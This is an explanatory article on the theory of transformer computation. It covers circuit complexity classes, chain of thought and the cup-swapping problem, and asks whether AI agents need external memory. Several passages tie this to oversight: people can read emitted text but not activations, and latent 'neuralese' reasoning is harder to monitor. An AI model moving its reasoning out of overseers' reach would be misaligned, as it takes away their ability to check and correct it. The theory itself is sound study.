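# Do capable AI agents need external memory? What the theory of transformer computation implies

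## Where can a transformer keep its working state?

Nearly all of today's large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with other software. The model writes an action, such as a search or a file edit, a program carries it out, and the result becomes part of the model's next input. Developers usually give agents external memory, which is state that the system can write and later read, stored outside the network's activations (its internal numbers). Examples include files, databases and text the model has already produced. Whether a capable agent must have such memory is partly a mathematical question, because a transformer's design restricts how a result from one moment can influence later work. The answer also matters to people who monitor AI systems, because they can read text but cannot read the inside of a network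 in the same way.

### From text to the next token

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and mixes in information about the token's position. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer takes in and puts out one vector per token, and these intermediate vectors are called activations. Designers fix the number of layers when they build the model, so it does not grow with the length of the text.

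Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. In the standard formulation, which Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, set out, the layer multiplies the vector at each position by three matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update position *i*, it compares the query at *i* with the key at each position *j*, turns the resulting scores into weights α that add up to 1, and takes the weighted sum of the values *v*:

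$$\sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

The condition *j* ≤ *i* is called masking. In a model that generates text, each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions. The layer's second part, the feed-forward part, then processes the vector at each position separately.

After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to compute a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. Each run of the network, from the input tokens to the next output token, is called a forward pass. The new token is added to the end of the input for the next pass, so a thousand-token answer takes a thousand passes. Many models generate intermediate steps before the answer. This text, which becomes part of the input to later passes, is called a chain of thought (CoT); older papers also call it a scratchpad.

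### One intermediate result on its way through the network

Suppose a prompt describes five cups in a row with a ball under cup 1. It then lists a series of swaps, such as cups 1 and 4, then 4 and 2, then 2 and 5, and ends with the question of where the ball is.

Take an imaginary model with twelve layers, and say that it needs three layers to work out the effect of one swap. After layer 3, the vector at the first swap contains the information that the ball is under cup 4. Which parts of the network can use that? The rule is short. Write $x_i^{(\ell)}$ for the vector at position *i* after layer *ℓ*. Then

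$$x_i^{(\ell)} = F_\ell\left(x_1^{(\ell-1)}, \ldots, x_i^{(\ell-1)}\right)$$

where $F_\ell$ stands for everything layer *ℓ* does. Each vector depends only on vectors from the layer below, at the same position or earlier ones. So layer 4 at the second swap can pick up "cup 4" and start on the next update, which is ready after layer 6. The third is ready after layer 9 and the fourth after layer 12. For the fifth swap there are no layers left. Layers 1 to 3 sit idle as far as this result is concerned, because nothing inside the pass leads back down to them.

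A more efficient network would combine the swaps in pairs, the first with the second and the third with the fourth, then combine the pairs, and so on. Four rounds cover sixteen swaps instead of four. But each doubling of the list requires another round, and the number of layers stays at twelve. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that in a network of *L* layers, information travels at most *L* steps within one pass, however long the input.

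If the model emits its result as text, such as "after four swaps the ball is under cup 3", the software appends these tokens to the input, and they enter at layer 1 like any others. All twelve layers are then available for the remaining swaps. A model that writes a hundred such notes can run a chain of computation more than 1,200 layers long. For a model of this design, as He and colleagues stress, the only way to add depth is to emit a token and take it back in as input.

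Each token carries only a little information from the last layer back to layer 1, though. The vector at the last layer may have thousands of entries, while a token is one choice from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000, which is at most about 17 bits. Whatever the model leaves out of the text does not get back to layer 1.

To avoid repeating work, the software stores the keys and values computed for earlier tokens in the KV cache, and later tokens read them through attention. But if a result first appears in the output of layer 10 of a 12-layer model, a later token can't read it until layer 11, which leaves only two layers to use it. The cache therefore preserves a lot of information without increasing the number of sequential steps the model can perform.

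### Six places for state

| Place | Can the system write to it during a task? | Can a person read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Activations of the current pass | Yes, at every layer | Not directly; research tools recover part of the content |
| KV cache | Yes, with every token | Not directly, for the same reason |
| Emitted text, including CoT | Yes, one token per pass | Yes |
| Vectors fed back as input | Yes, in models built for it | Not directly |
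| Files and databases | Yes, if the agent has a tool for it | Yes, where they hold text |
| Weights | Not in ordinary use | Not directly |

The KV cache consists of numbers the network computed for its own use, so it belongs with the activations and does not count as external memory. Emitted text does count, even when it exists only in the model's input. People can read this text, but Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, describes a model's notes to itself as a useful but incomplete record of what happens inside the model.

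The fourth row covers models that use their last vector directly as the next input, instead of first narrowing it to a single token. A related design, the looped transformer (also called recurrent depth), applies the same block of layers several times before it emits a token. Both allow latent reasoning, which is multi-step computation in vectors instead of text. Hashim explains that "neuralese" is the informal word for reasoning in a form that people cannot reliably understand.

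With files and databases, the network itself never touches the disk. The model emits text, a program interprets it as an instruction to save or fetch something, and the fetched material comes back as tokens at layer 1. A file is therefore much like emitted text that outlasts the current input. (Deployed agents also leave logs and other persistent stores, which raise monitoring questions of their own.)

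Weights are the entries of the matrices in every layer. They hold what the model learned in training and, as Kolaitis and Sengupta note, stay fixed while the model runs. A developer can retrain a model on records of its earlier work, but the model ordinarily cannot save an intermediate result in its weights during a task.

### Serial steps and storage are different needs

When an agent's failure is blamed on a lack of memory, the agent may be short of storage, which is room to keep information. It may also be short of serial steps, which are operations that must happen in order because each needs the result of the one before. A computation's serial depth is the length of its longest chain of such steps.

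Looking up a name in a directory of a million entries takes a lot of storage but very few serial steps, since a million clerks could each check one entry at once. The cup game takes little storage but many serial steps if the player follows the swaps in order, because the player has to remember only a number from 1 to 5 but must update it repeatedly. More storage can partly make up for fewer serial steps, and vice versa. For example, combining swaps in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, reduces a thousand updates to ten rounds but requires holding hundreds of partial results at once.

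A longer context window (the amount of text a model can take in at one time) helps with the directory but not with the cups, because more input makes the computation wider without making it deeper, as He and colleagues point out. A database that the model consults once has the same limitation. Emitted text supplies both storage and extra steps, which is probably why people so easily confuse the two. A looped transformer supplies extra steps without storing anything outside the network. So the claim that agents need external memory can mean that they need storage or that they need more steps than one pass provides, and each claim needs its own evidence.

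### What weights could compute and what training finds

*What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023), a survey by Strobl and colleagues, divides theoretical work on transformers into studies of expressivity and studies of trainability. Expressivity is what a transformer could compute with some setting of its weights, whether or not training finds that setting. Trainability, or learnability, is whether training in practice finds weights that compute a given function.

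Most of the exact theorems concern expressivity, which is what a transformer can compute under some setting of its weights. If no setting solves a problem, no amount of training will produce a model that does. He and colleagues can therefore state their results for every transformer, regardless of its training. A positive theorem is less useful in practice because its proof usually constructs suitable weights by hand. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them gradually, so it may never find the ones in the proof.

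The theorems describe what happens as the input grows without bound. Even if no fixed network can play the cup game at every length, a hundred-layer network could still play it without error for fifty swaps. Kolaitis and Sengupta say that a central challenge for the field is to relate the formal results to the behavior of trained models.

### Circuits and the complexity classes

To state the limits exactly, theorists compare transformers with Boolean circuits. A circuit is a network of gates without loops. Each gate takes in bits (0 or 1) and outputs one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, which measures total work. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which measures the number of serial steps. Each circuit handles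 inputs of only one length *n*, so theorists study families with one circuit for each *n*, and usually require that a simple procedure can generate every circuit in the family. The comparison suits transformers because a transformer also has a fixed number of stages that each do a lot of work in parallel.

A complexity class is a set of problems that can be solved with a given amount of resources. Six classes matter for transformers, and each contains the one before it. In the circuit classes below, circuit size may grow only polynomially, meaning no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³.

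AC0 circuits have constant depth and use AND and OR gates that accept any number of inputs. Adding two long numbers is in AC0 because a circuit can work out the carries into all columns at once, instead of one column at a time as people do. For each column, it checks whether some column to the right produces a carry and all those in between pass it on.

TC0 is AC0 plus majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. Sorting and multiplication are both in TC0. A single forward pass of a standard transformer also stays within TC0, given modest assumptions about numerical precision.

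NC1 allows depth to grow with the logarithm of *n*, so doubling the input adds only a fixed number of levels, but each gate gets at most two inputs. Each swap in the cup game is a permutation of five objects, and tracking the cups means composing a long string of these permutations. Barrington proved in 1989 that this problem is complete for NC1, meaning that every other problem in the class can be converted into it by simple means. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) restates the theorem. If TC0 circuits could compose such permutations at every length, TC0 and NC1 would be the same class.

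L, or logarithmic space, is the class of problems that an ordinary program can solve with working memory proportional to the logarithm of *n*. The input doesn't count toward this memory, and the program can read it but not change it. This is enough memory to keep track of a few positions in the input. For example, suppose each location in a treasure hunt holds one clue naming the next location, and the problem is to decide whether the trail from the front door ever reaches the treasure. The program only needs to store its current location and the number of clues it has followed, and it answers no if that number exceeds the number of locations.

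In NL, the program has the same small memory but can also guess. It solves a problem if some sequence of guesses leads it to answer yes exactly when the right answer is yes. The standard example is deciding whether a driver can get from the station to the harbor in a town with one-way streets. The program guesses a turn at each junction and remembers only the current junction.

P contains every problem that an ordinary program can solve in polynomial time, using as much memory as it can fill in that time. One example is computing the last cell of a large spreadsheet in which each formula depends on earlier cells. This problem is P-complete when each cell holds only yes or no.

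In symbols, with ⊊ for a containment that mathematicians have proved to be strict and ⊆ for one that might still be an equality:

AC0 ⊊ TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ NL ⊆ P

Only the first gap has been proved. No constant-depth, polynomial-size family of circuits with AND, OR and NOT gates computes majority. Most complexity theorists believe that the other classes differ too, but in August 2026 Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed it as an open possibility that even TC0 and P, the two ends of the remaining chain, are equal.

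Major results in complexity theory since then have not changed this. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. In *Open No More* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow highlighted the proof that L = RL = BPL, which means that random coin flips don't let logarithmic-space algorithms solve any more problems. This proof shows that classes are equal rather than separating them. Fortnow's index of the release's results in theoretical computer science, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), includes no separation anywhere between TC0 and P. In November Anthropic posted a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, an analog of P ≠ NP for circuits that add and multiply. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the same blog, Fortnow called it the most important complexity result of the year so far but added that it supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes.

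Experts disagree about how long this will last. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that a proof of P ≠ NP now felt close, partly because of a new lower bound on the computation needed to multiply matrices. Aaronson had never expected that kind of result to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. Eight days later, Fortnow (2026) wrote in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* that he expected no such proof in his lifetime, by people or machines. NP, the class of problems whose solutions a program can check in polynomial time, contains P, so even that proof would leave the order of the classes inside P unsettled.

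For transformers, the most important gap is between TC0 and NC1. He and colleagues assume that their main test problem, a version of the cup game, is hard for TC0. The claim that a single forward pass cannot track the ball through an arbitrarily long list of swaps depends on TC0 ≠ NC1, which is well supported but unproven.

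## What can a fixed-depth transformer compute in one pass?

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a single forward pass stays within TC0 for any transformer that has a fixed number of layers and keeps each internal vector to at most *c* log *n* bits, where *n* is the number of input tokens and *c* is some constant. This means that a family of circuits with constant depth and polynomial size computes the same output as the transformer. The circuits use threshold gates, which compare the number of 1s among their inputs with a fixed number *k*. A majority gate with some of its inputs fixed can make the same comparison.

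The result depends on the limit on precision. With log *n* bits, a vector can hold the number of any position in the input, so one token can point to another, but the whole input doesn't fit, so the network has to spread the work across positions. Older proofs that transformers can simulate any computer program assumed infinite precision, which lets a single number store unlimited information. Merrill and Sabharwal consider this unrealistic, since real hardware gives each number at most 64 bits.

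The theorem concerns the computation from the input to a single output. It does not apply when a model can reread what it has written, a case the next section covers.

### Turning a layer into a circuit

The proof replaces each part of the network with a small circuit and then stacks the circuits. It needs two tools.

A circuit can compute any function of *c* log *n* bits with a lookup table. The table needs only $2^{c \log n} = n^c$ rows, one for each possible input. The circuit uses one AND gate to recognize each input, and one OR gate per output bit to combine the inputs for which that bit should be 1. With NOT gates at the bottom, the circuit has depth 3 however complicated the function is. For a thousand tokens and *c* = 2, the table has about a million rows.

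The other tool adds *n* numbers at once. Attention needs it because it sums over the whole input, which is far too much data for a table. By a classical result, threshold circuits can add *n* whole numbers of *n* bits each in constant depth. A transformer uses floating-point numbers, each a short whole number multiplied by a power of two. The circuit shifts them all by the same amount so that they become whole numbers, adds them exactly and keeps the leading digits. The shifted numbers may be long, but their length stays polynomial in *n* because the exponents have only about log *n* bits. We call the depth of this circuit $d_\oplus$.

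One attention layer then takes five stages at each position *i*:

1. Compute the score between position *i* and every position *j*, including the exponential that softmax uses. Each score is a function of two short vectors, so a table of depth 3 is enough, and all the tables work at the same time.
2. Add the scores to get the total by which softmax divides, at depth $d_\oplus$.
3. Divide each score by the total and multiply the vector at *j* by the result, using tables of depth 3.
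4. Add these weighted vectors, at depth $d_\oplus$.
5. Combine the results of all attention heads (the separate attention operations that a layer runs side by side) with the old vector at *i*, and apply the feed-forward part, using a table of depth 3.

This makes $9 + 2d_\oplus$ per layer. Converting the tokens to vectors at the start costs another 3, so a transformer of *d* layers becomes a circuit of depth

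$$3 + (9 + 2d_\oplus)\,d$$

The input length *n* does not appear in the formula. When the input grows from a thousand tokens to a million, the circuit gets much wider but no deeper.

If every input length could have its own unrelated circuit, someone could build the answers in by hand, and such circuit families can "solve" problems that no program can. To rule this out, Merrill and Sabharwal also showed that a single program with logarithmic memory can print the circuit for any input length *n*, a property called uniformity.

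The proof bounds the circuit's depth much more tightly than its size. A vector of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each has 65,536 bits, while log₂ of a million tokens is about 20, so the constant *c* would have to be over 3,000. The table for a pair of vectors would have $2^{131{,}072}$ rows. This circuit is too large to build, and an efficient one would do the arithmetic directly. But the size doesn't affect the question of serial steps, which depends only on depth.

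The bound is also close to exact. Kolaitis and Sengupta cite a proof that log-precision transformers can compute everything in TC0 if their vectors may get longer as the input does. Merrill and Sabharwal constructed a transformer with 2*d* layers that computes the output of any threshold circuit of depth *d* described in its prompt. A single pass can therefore do a great deal, as long as the work can be done in parallel.

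They suggest that this tradeoff is general. Developers chose transformers because the hardware can process all positions of a training text at once, and any architecture that parallelizes as well probably has similar limits. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) supports this with a finding about a rival design. State-space models such as S4 and Mamba are also in TC0, even though they appear to carry a running state from token to token.

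### Hard attention and fixed precision

The proof needs threshold gates because softmax attention can spread its weight over the whole input. Theorists also study simpler versions, such as unique hard attention, where each position reads only the position with the highest score. Kolaitis and Sengupta list the bound for this version as AC0, even if the numbers can have any precision.

A circuit can find the highest score without adding anything. It compares all pairs of scores at once, then uses AND gates to check which score beats all the others. High precision doesn't help, because each vector now depends on a fixed number of vectors from the layer below. The number of possible vectors stays polynomial, so a label of about log *n* bits is enough to tell them apart.

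Softmax attention is also limited to AC0 if its precision stays constant while the input grows. In the simplest case, the software sets every attention weight below 1/256 to zero. The weights add up to 1, so at most 256 positions can contribute, however long the input is. AND and OR gates can count up to a fixed number. For example, a circuit can check for at least three 1s with one AND gate for every triple of inputs and one OR gate that combines the AND gates' outputs.

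Deployed models have constant precision, so strictly speaking they belong to the lower class. Theorists usually assume logarithmic precision instead because, as Kolaitis and Sengupta explain, a model with constant precision can't attend evenly to arbitrarily long text. This assumption is safe for upper bounds, since a model that can't compute something with logarithmic precision can't compute it with less.

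### A list of swaps, worked through

Suppose five objects, A to E, start in places 1 to 5, and a list of instructions swaps the objects in places 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 2 and 4, then 1 and 4. The row ABCDE becomes CBADE, then CBEDA, CDEBA and finally BDECA, with A in place 5. If the first two swaps are done in the opposite order, the row ends as BDAEC, with A in place 3.

Order matters here, but not in every problem about changing state. Merrill and colleagues give the example of a text that describes a light switch being flipped repeatedly. To know whether the light is on, it is enough to count the flips and check whether the total is odd. The count is one large sum, so the problem is in TC0. No such count is known for the problem with five objects.

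Combining the instructions in pairs, as in the cup game, takes about log₂ *n* rounds. Five objects can be arranged in 120 ways, so each combination is one lookup in a table of 120 × 120 = 14,400 rows. No one knows whether a cleverer method could need only a fixed number of rounds, but Barrington's theorem is the main reason to doubt it.

The theorem works by turning logic into shuffling. Suppose α and β are two shuffles of the five objects, and *x* and *y* are two bits. Write four instructions:

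1. If *x* is 1, do α.
2. If *y* is 1, do β.
3. If *x* is 1, undo α.
4. If *y* is 1, undo β.

If *x* is 0, at most β and its reversal happen, and they cancel. If *y* is 0, the same is true of α and its reversal. If both are 1, all four shuffles happen, and with five objects they need not cancel. For example, let α move objects around the circle 1→2→3→4→5→1, and β around 1→3→5→4→2→1. An object that starts in place 1 goes to 2, back to 1, then to 5 and then to 3. Together, the four shuffles move the objects around the circle 1→3→2→5→4→1. So the row changes exactly when *x* and *y* are both 1, which means the list has computed *x* AND *y*.

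The result is again a circle through all five places, so after relabeling the places, it can serve as α or β for the next gate up. NOT gates need only a small adjustment, and OR can be built from AND and NOT. Each level of the circuit makes the list at most four times as long. An NC1 circuit has *k* log₂ *n* levels for some constant *k*, so the list grows to at most about $4^{k \log_2 n} = n^{2k}$ instructions, which is polynomial. Every problem in NC1 can therefore be turned into a list of shuffles of five objects, each of which takes at most four swaps.

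The trick fails with four objects or fewer, because when each round's output becomes the next round's input, after at most three rounds every resulting shuffle leaves every object in place.

If some fixed-depth transformer gave the right answer for every list of swaps, of any length, then by Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem a TC0 circuit could do the same, and TC0 would equal NC1. So if TC0 ≠ NC1, no such transformer exists.

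Researchers now use the problem as a test. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) trains language models on it, and *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) turns it into a video. It also occurs in more ordinary tasks. Merrill and colleagues show how to encode it in Python assignments, in a story about people trading coins, and in chess, where a fixed sequence of twelve moves swaps two pieces.

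The format of a task can determine whether it is hard. The chess result requires a notation that gives only the starting and target square of each move. Standard notation, which also names the piece, may make the problem easier. A well-known test of tracking objects through a story isn't NC1-complete in its usual format. So a model won't necessarily fail when a text describes many changes.

### Finding out whether two places are connected

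The graph connectivity problem is to decide, from a list of links between points, whether some path leads from point *s* to point *t*. When all links work in both directions, the problem is complete for L. If a fixed-depth transformer could always solve it, TC0 would therefore contain all of L, including NC1.

The natural parallel method also takes more rounds as the graph grows. The network starts with the pairs of points that have a direct link. In each round, it checks for every pair whether both can already reach some midpoint. This doubles the length of the paths it can find, from one link to two, then four, then eight, so a graph of a thousand points takes ten rounds.

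Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, asked whether many attempts could make up for the missing depth. In their version of the problem, *s* connects to exactly one of two points, so a random guess is right half the time. Each attempt may write only a fixed number of tokens, and the final answer is a majority vote over polynomially many independent attempts. If TC0 does not contain L, the accuracy of the vote gets arbitrarily close to one half as the graphs grow. This is because the attempts run in parallel and the vote adds only a threshold gate, so the whole procedure is still in TC0.

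### Why extra width does not help

Designers can also widen the network by giving each vector more entries. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a wider network still can't compute anything outside TC0, as long as its depth is fixed, its width grows no faster than some polynomial in *n*, and a program with logarithmic memory can generate its weights. Longer vectors would make the lookup tables from the earlier proof too large, but a circuit can instead multiply individual entries and add up the products, for all entries at once. Widening the vectors therefore adds gates that work in parallel, but doesn't increase the number that must work one after another. The same holds for padding tokens, which a later section covers.

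Width starts to help when it grows faster than any polynomial, because the network can then store the answers to long stretches of the problem. For example, it could split a list of *n* shuffles into blocks of √*n*, look up the result of each block, and then look up the combined result. This takes two rounds, but the table has $120^{\sqrt{n}}$ rows, which is about 6 × 10²⁰ for a hundred shuffles. More rounds make the table smaller, but for any fixed number of rounds its size still grows faster than any polynomial.

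Merrill and Sabharwal also measured the effect of width in training. They trained six-layer transformers with vectors of 128 to 1,024 entries on a version of the five-object problem that is equally hard in theory, and recorded the longest list *n* on which a model stayed at least 95% accurate. The results fit the formula

$$n = 7.2 \log_2 w - 41.7$$

where *w* is the width. By this formula, making the network eight times wider raises the length from about 9 shuffles to about 30. If the trend continued, a list of 100 would require a width of roughly 840,000. That is a long way to extend a line through four widths, all from small models, but the points lie close to the line (*r*² = 0.98).

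According to the same paper, a transformer with $4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$ layers and the right weights can track five objects through any list of up to *n* steps. For 262,144 steps, that is 77 layers. The theorems therefore still allow a deep model to succeed on every list a person is likely to give it, provided that training produces such weights.

### Which limits rest on a conjecture

The swap and connectivity results each show that a problem is at least as hard as everything in some class. To conclude that a single pass can't solve the problem, we must also assume that the class isn't contained in TC0. Merrill and Sabharwal give several more examples in their 2022 paper.

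| Problem | A single pass cannot solve it at every length if |
|---|---|
| Tracking five objects through swaps; evaluating a logical formula | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Connectivity in a graph with two-way links | TC0 does not contain L |
| Deciding whether a set of if-then rules (Horn clauses) is free of contradiction; checking whether a given grammar (of the context-free kind) generates a given sentence | TC0 ≠ P |
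| Deciding whether a logical formula can be made true (SAT) | TC0 ≠ NP |

The assumptions get weaker from top to bottom. If TC0 ≠ NC1, all the others follow, because each class in the table contains the one before it. The limit on tracking swaps, which theorists discuss most, therefore rests on the strongest assumption and is the most likely to be overturned. Even if someone found a constant-depth method for tracking swaps of five objects, a single pass might still be unable to check sentences against a given grammar.

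Merrill and colleagues point out that no one has proved that any problem in P lies outside TC0. An unconditional limit on what a transformer can compute in a single pass must therefore rest on something other than the TC0 upper bound.

### Limits that need no conjecture

Merrill and Sabharwal credit Hahn (2020) and Hao and colleagues (2022) with showing that hard-attention transformers can't compute anything outside AC0. This class provably does not contain majority, the problem of deciding whether a string has more 1s than 0s, so a hard-attention transformer can't solve it at every length. Softmax attention, the only kind in wide use, can easily take the average needed to solve it.

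For softmax attention, the unconditional results count how much information a layer can move. Suppose a prompt lists the author of each of *n* books and the birthplace of each of *n* authors, and then asks where the author of one particular book was born. This is the composition of two functions, *f*(*g*(*x*)). *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) contains a proof that one attention layer can't do this reliably when

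$$n \log n > H(d+1)p$$

where *H* is the number of attention heads, *d* the number of entries in the vector that each head passes on, and *p* the number of bits per entry. The right side is the amount of information that the layer can bring to the last position. The left side is the size of the table of birthplaces. When the last position reads this table, it doesn't yet know who the author is, so it would have to bring back enough of the table to cover every possibility. With 96 heads, 128 entries and 16 bits, the bound takes effect at a little over 14,000 authors. A second layer removes the difficulty, because the model can look up the author first and the birthplace afterwards.

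Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extended this to any constant number of layers, without assuming anything about complexity classes. Their problem is like tracing a train journey through a series of timetables. Each timetable gives the next station for a given current station and day of travel. The prompt starts with the timetable for the last leg and ends with the starting station and the days of travel.

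Because of masking, the positions that hold the timetables don't know the days, and they can't combine two legs into one in advance. Only the end of the prompt has all the information, and it has to follow the route leg by leg, one per layer. Chen and colleagues prove that a transformer with *L* layers can't solve the *L*-step problem if

$$Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L}}$$

A very small transformer can do it with one more layer. An encoder, in which every position can attend to the whole input, needs only about log *L* layers, because its timetable positions can attend to the days and combine legs in pairs. A one-layer model can also do it if it is allowed to write down each station.

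The proof depends on masking, which stops positions from looking ahead. Chen and colleagues show that proving a similar bound for encoders would lead to a breakthrough in circuit complexity, which may explain why nobody has proved one. Masking let them treat the network as a conversation with *L* rounds between players who each hold one timetable. They then showed that after every round, the later players still can't tell a large set of timetables apart.

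The theorem matters more in principle than as a limit on real systems. For two layers the exponent is 1/256, so even for a tiny model with *Hdp* = 100, the bound applies only when the prompt has more than about 10⁵¹² tokens. Each number of layers also has its own hard task, which one additional layer solves. Chen and colleagues proved that some tasks get exponentially harder when a model loses a single layer. The stronger claim, that one fixed task such as the swaps is too hard for transformers of any fixed depth, still depends on the conjectures.

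### What the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis changes

In October 2026 one of the best-known conjectures in complexity theory turned out to be false. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) concerns 3-SAT, the problem of whether a certain kind of logical formula with *n* variables can be made true. It held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some constant *c* > 0. The strong version, SETH, held that for longer clauses no algorithm does much better than trying all $2^n$ combinations. OpenAI's algorithm takes roughly

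$$2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$$

steps, which refutes both, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. Anthropic published its own refutation, and a month later a simpler one appeared, according to Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

Some results about transformers did rely on these hypotheses. Ordinary attention compares every token with every other, which takes about *n*² steps, so developers would like a faster method. Alman and Song proved in 2023 that if SETH is true, no algorithm can closely approximate attention in substantially less than quadratic time when the entries of the query and key matrices are large enough. Related bounds start from the orthogonal vectors problem, which is to decide whether a set of *n* vectors contains two at right angles. SETH implies that this problem also takes nearly *n*² steps.

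The refutation of SETH removes the basis for these bounds, but it doesn't give a faster way to compute attention. The old argument was that a fast method for orthogonal vectors would give a fast method for SAT, which SETH ruled out. Now that a fast method for SAT exists, the argument no longer leads to a contradiction, and whether the bounds hold is an open question again. As Computational Complexity points out, the consequences of ETH and SETH may still be true.

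None of the proofs in this section uses ETH or SETH, which concern how long the best algorithm for a very hard problem must run. The separation of TC0 from NC1 is about whether easy problems can be solved in a constant number of parallel rounds. For example, an ordinary program can track five objects by going through the list once. A faster algorithm for SAT would therefore have no direct bearing on whether a constant number of rounds is enough.

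The same goes for another major result from the autumn. According to Aaronson, OpenAI has proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, so the fastest method for multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes about $n^{9/4}$ operations. This is a bound on total work. Each entry of the product is a single sum of products, so multiplying two matrices of whole numbers is in TC0 whatever the exponent is.

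As of early December 2026, TC0 ≠ NC1 and the weaker separations in the table are neither proved nor refuted. The refutation of ETH is still a reason for some caution. Many theorists believed ETH too, and their main evidence was that nobody had found a better algorithm, which is also a large part of the case for TC0 ≠ NC1.

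## How much does writing out steps add, and how many steps are needed?

A transformer of fixed depth can get beyond TC0 by writing down intermediate results and rereading them, but how far it gets depends on how much it writes. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out this relationship for yes-or-no problems. They compare transformers with Turing machines, which are simple model computers that read and write symbols on a tape, one cell at a time. Let CoT(*t*(*n*)) be the set of problems that some transformer can solve if it writes *t*(*n*) tokens before its answer, where *n* is the length of the input. Then

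$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n)$$

$$\mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathsf{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2)$$

TIME(*t*) contains the problems that a Turing machine solves in at most a constant times *t* steps, and SPACE(*s*) contains those it solves with at most a constant times *s* tape cells. The tilde means that the bound ignores logarithmic factors. So a transformer that writes *t* tokens can solve any problem that a Turing machine solves in *t* steps and, once *t* is as large as *n*, only problems that a Turing machine can solve in about *t*² steps.

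Both upper bounds come from running the transformer on an ordinary computer. The model processes *n* + *t* tokens, and each one attends to at most *n* + *t* others, so the computer performs about (*n* + *t*)² operations, each of which takes little time. To save memory, the computer can store only the *t* tokens of the chain and recompute everything else as needed. One forward pass takes logarithmic working memory, because TC0 lies inside L.

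| Length of the chain | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| Proportional to log *n* | Nothing outside TC0 |
| Proportional to *n* | All regular languages and everything a Turing machine can do in linear time, but nothing that needs much more than quadratic time |
| Any polynomial in *n* | Exactly P |

A chain of logarithmic length adds nothing because a circuit can try all such chains at once. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the argument. For an input of 1,000 tokens, a chain of ten yes-or-no tokens has only 1,024 possible versions. For each version, the circuit uses one copy of the network per token to check whether the model would have written that token after the ones before it. The copies can run in parallel because each version already contains every token. Exactly one version passes, and the circuit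 outputs the answer that follows it. A chain of 1,000 tokens would have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ versions, and a circuit that tried them all would no longer have polynomial size.

Writing a number of steps proportional to the input length makes a clear difference. A finite automaton reads its input once, from left to right, and is always in one of a fixed number of states. The sets of strings that finite automata can recognize are called regular languages. Tracking the ball in the cup game takes five states, and tracking a row of five objects takes 120. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer can imitate any finite automaton on an input of *n* symbols by writing *n* + 1 tokens, one for each new state and one for the verdict. If TC0 ≠ NC1, no transformer of fixed depth can do this for every automaton in a single pass.

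No one knows whether a linear number of steps is enough to recognize every context-free language, the kind that simple grammars generate. The time bound implies that it is enough only if some algorithm recognizes all these languages in roughly quadratic time. The best known method takes about as long as multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices, and no one has proved that a quadratic method is impossible.

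When the chain's length is polynomial in the input's length, the two time bounds together show that transformers can solve exactly the problems in P. This was the first exact match between a type of transformer and a standard complexity class. P includes problems that a single pass probably can't solve, such as deciding whether a set of if-then rules is free of contradiction. But the chains can be very long. For finding a route through one-way streets, the theorem gives a chain of about *n*² tokens, or a million for an input of length 1,000.

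### Using text as a tape

The lower bound depends on simulating a Turing machine in text. At each step, a fixed table maps the machine's current state and the symbol in its current cell to the next state, the symbol to write and the direction to move. The transformer records these three things in one token per step, but it never writes out the whole tape.

For example, a machine might add 1 to the binary number 1011, which occupies cells 1 to 4. It starts at cell 4, carries to the left, then returns to the right.

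| Step | Cell | Symbol found | Token written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | carry, write 0, move left |
| 2 | 3 | 1 | carry, write 0, move left |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | return, write 1, move right |
| 4 | ? | ? | |

To write the fourth token, the model has to find out which symbol is now in the current cell. Kolaitis and Sengupta describe this as three operations:

1. Add up the moves so far. Two moves left and one right lead from cell 4 to cell 3.
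2. Find the most recent token that the model wrote while the machine was at cell 3. This is the second token.
3. Read the symbol in that token, which is 0.

The prompt still shows a 1 in cell 3, but the second token has replaced it. If no token has changed a cell, its original content still applies. The feed-forward part then looks up the state and the symbol in the machine's table and produces the next token. (In Merrill and Sabharwal's version, the machine has several tapes and can't overwrite its input, but each tape works in this way.)

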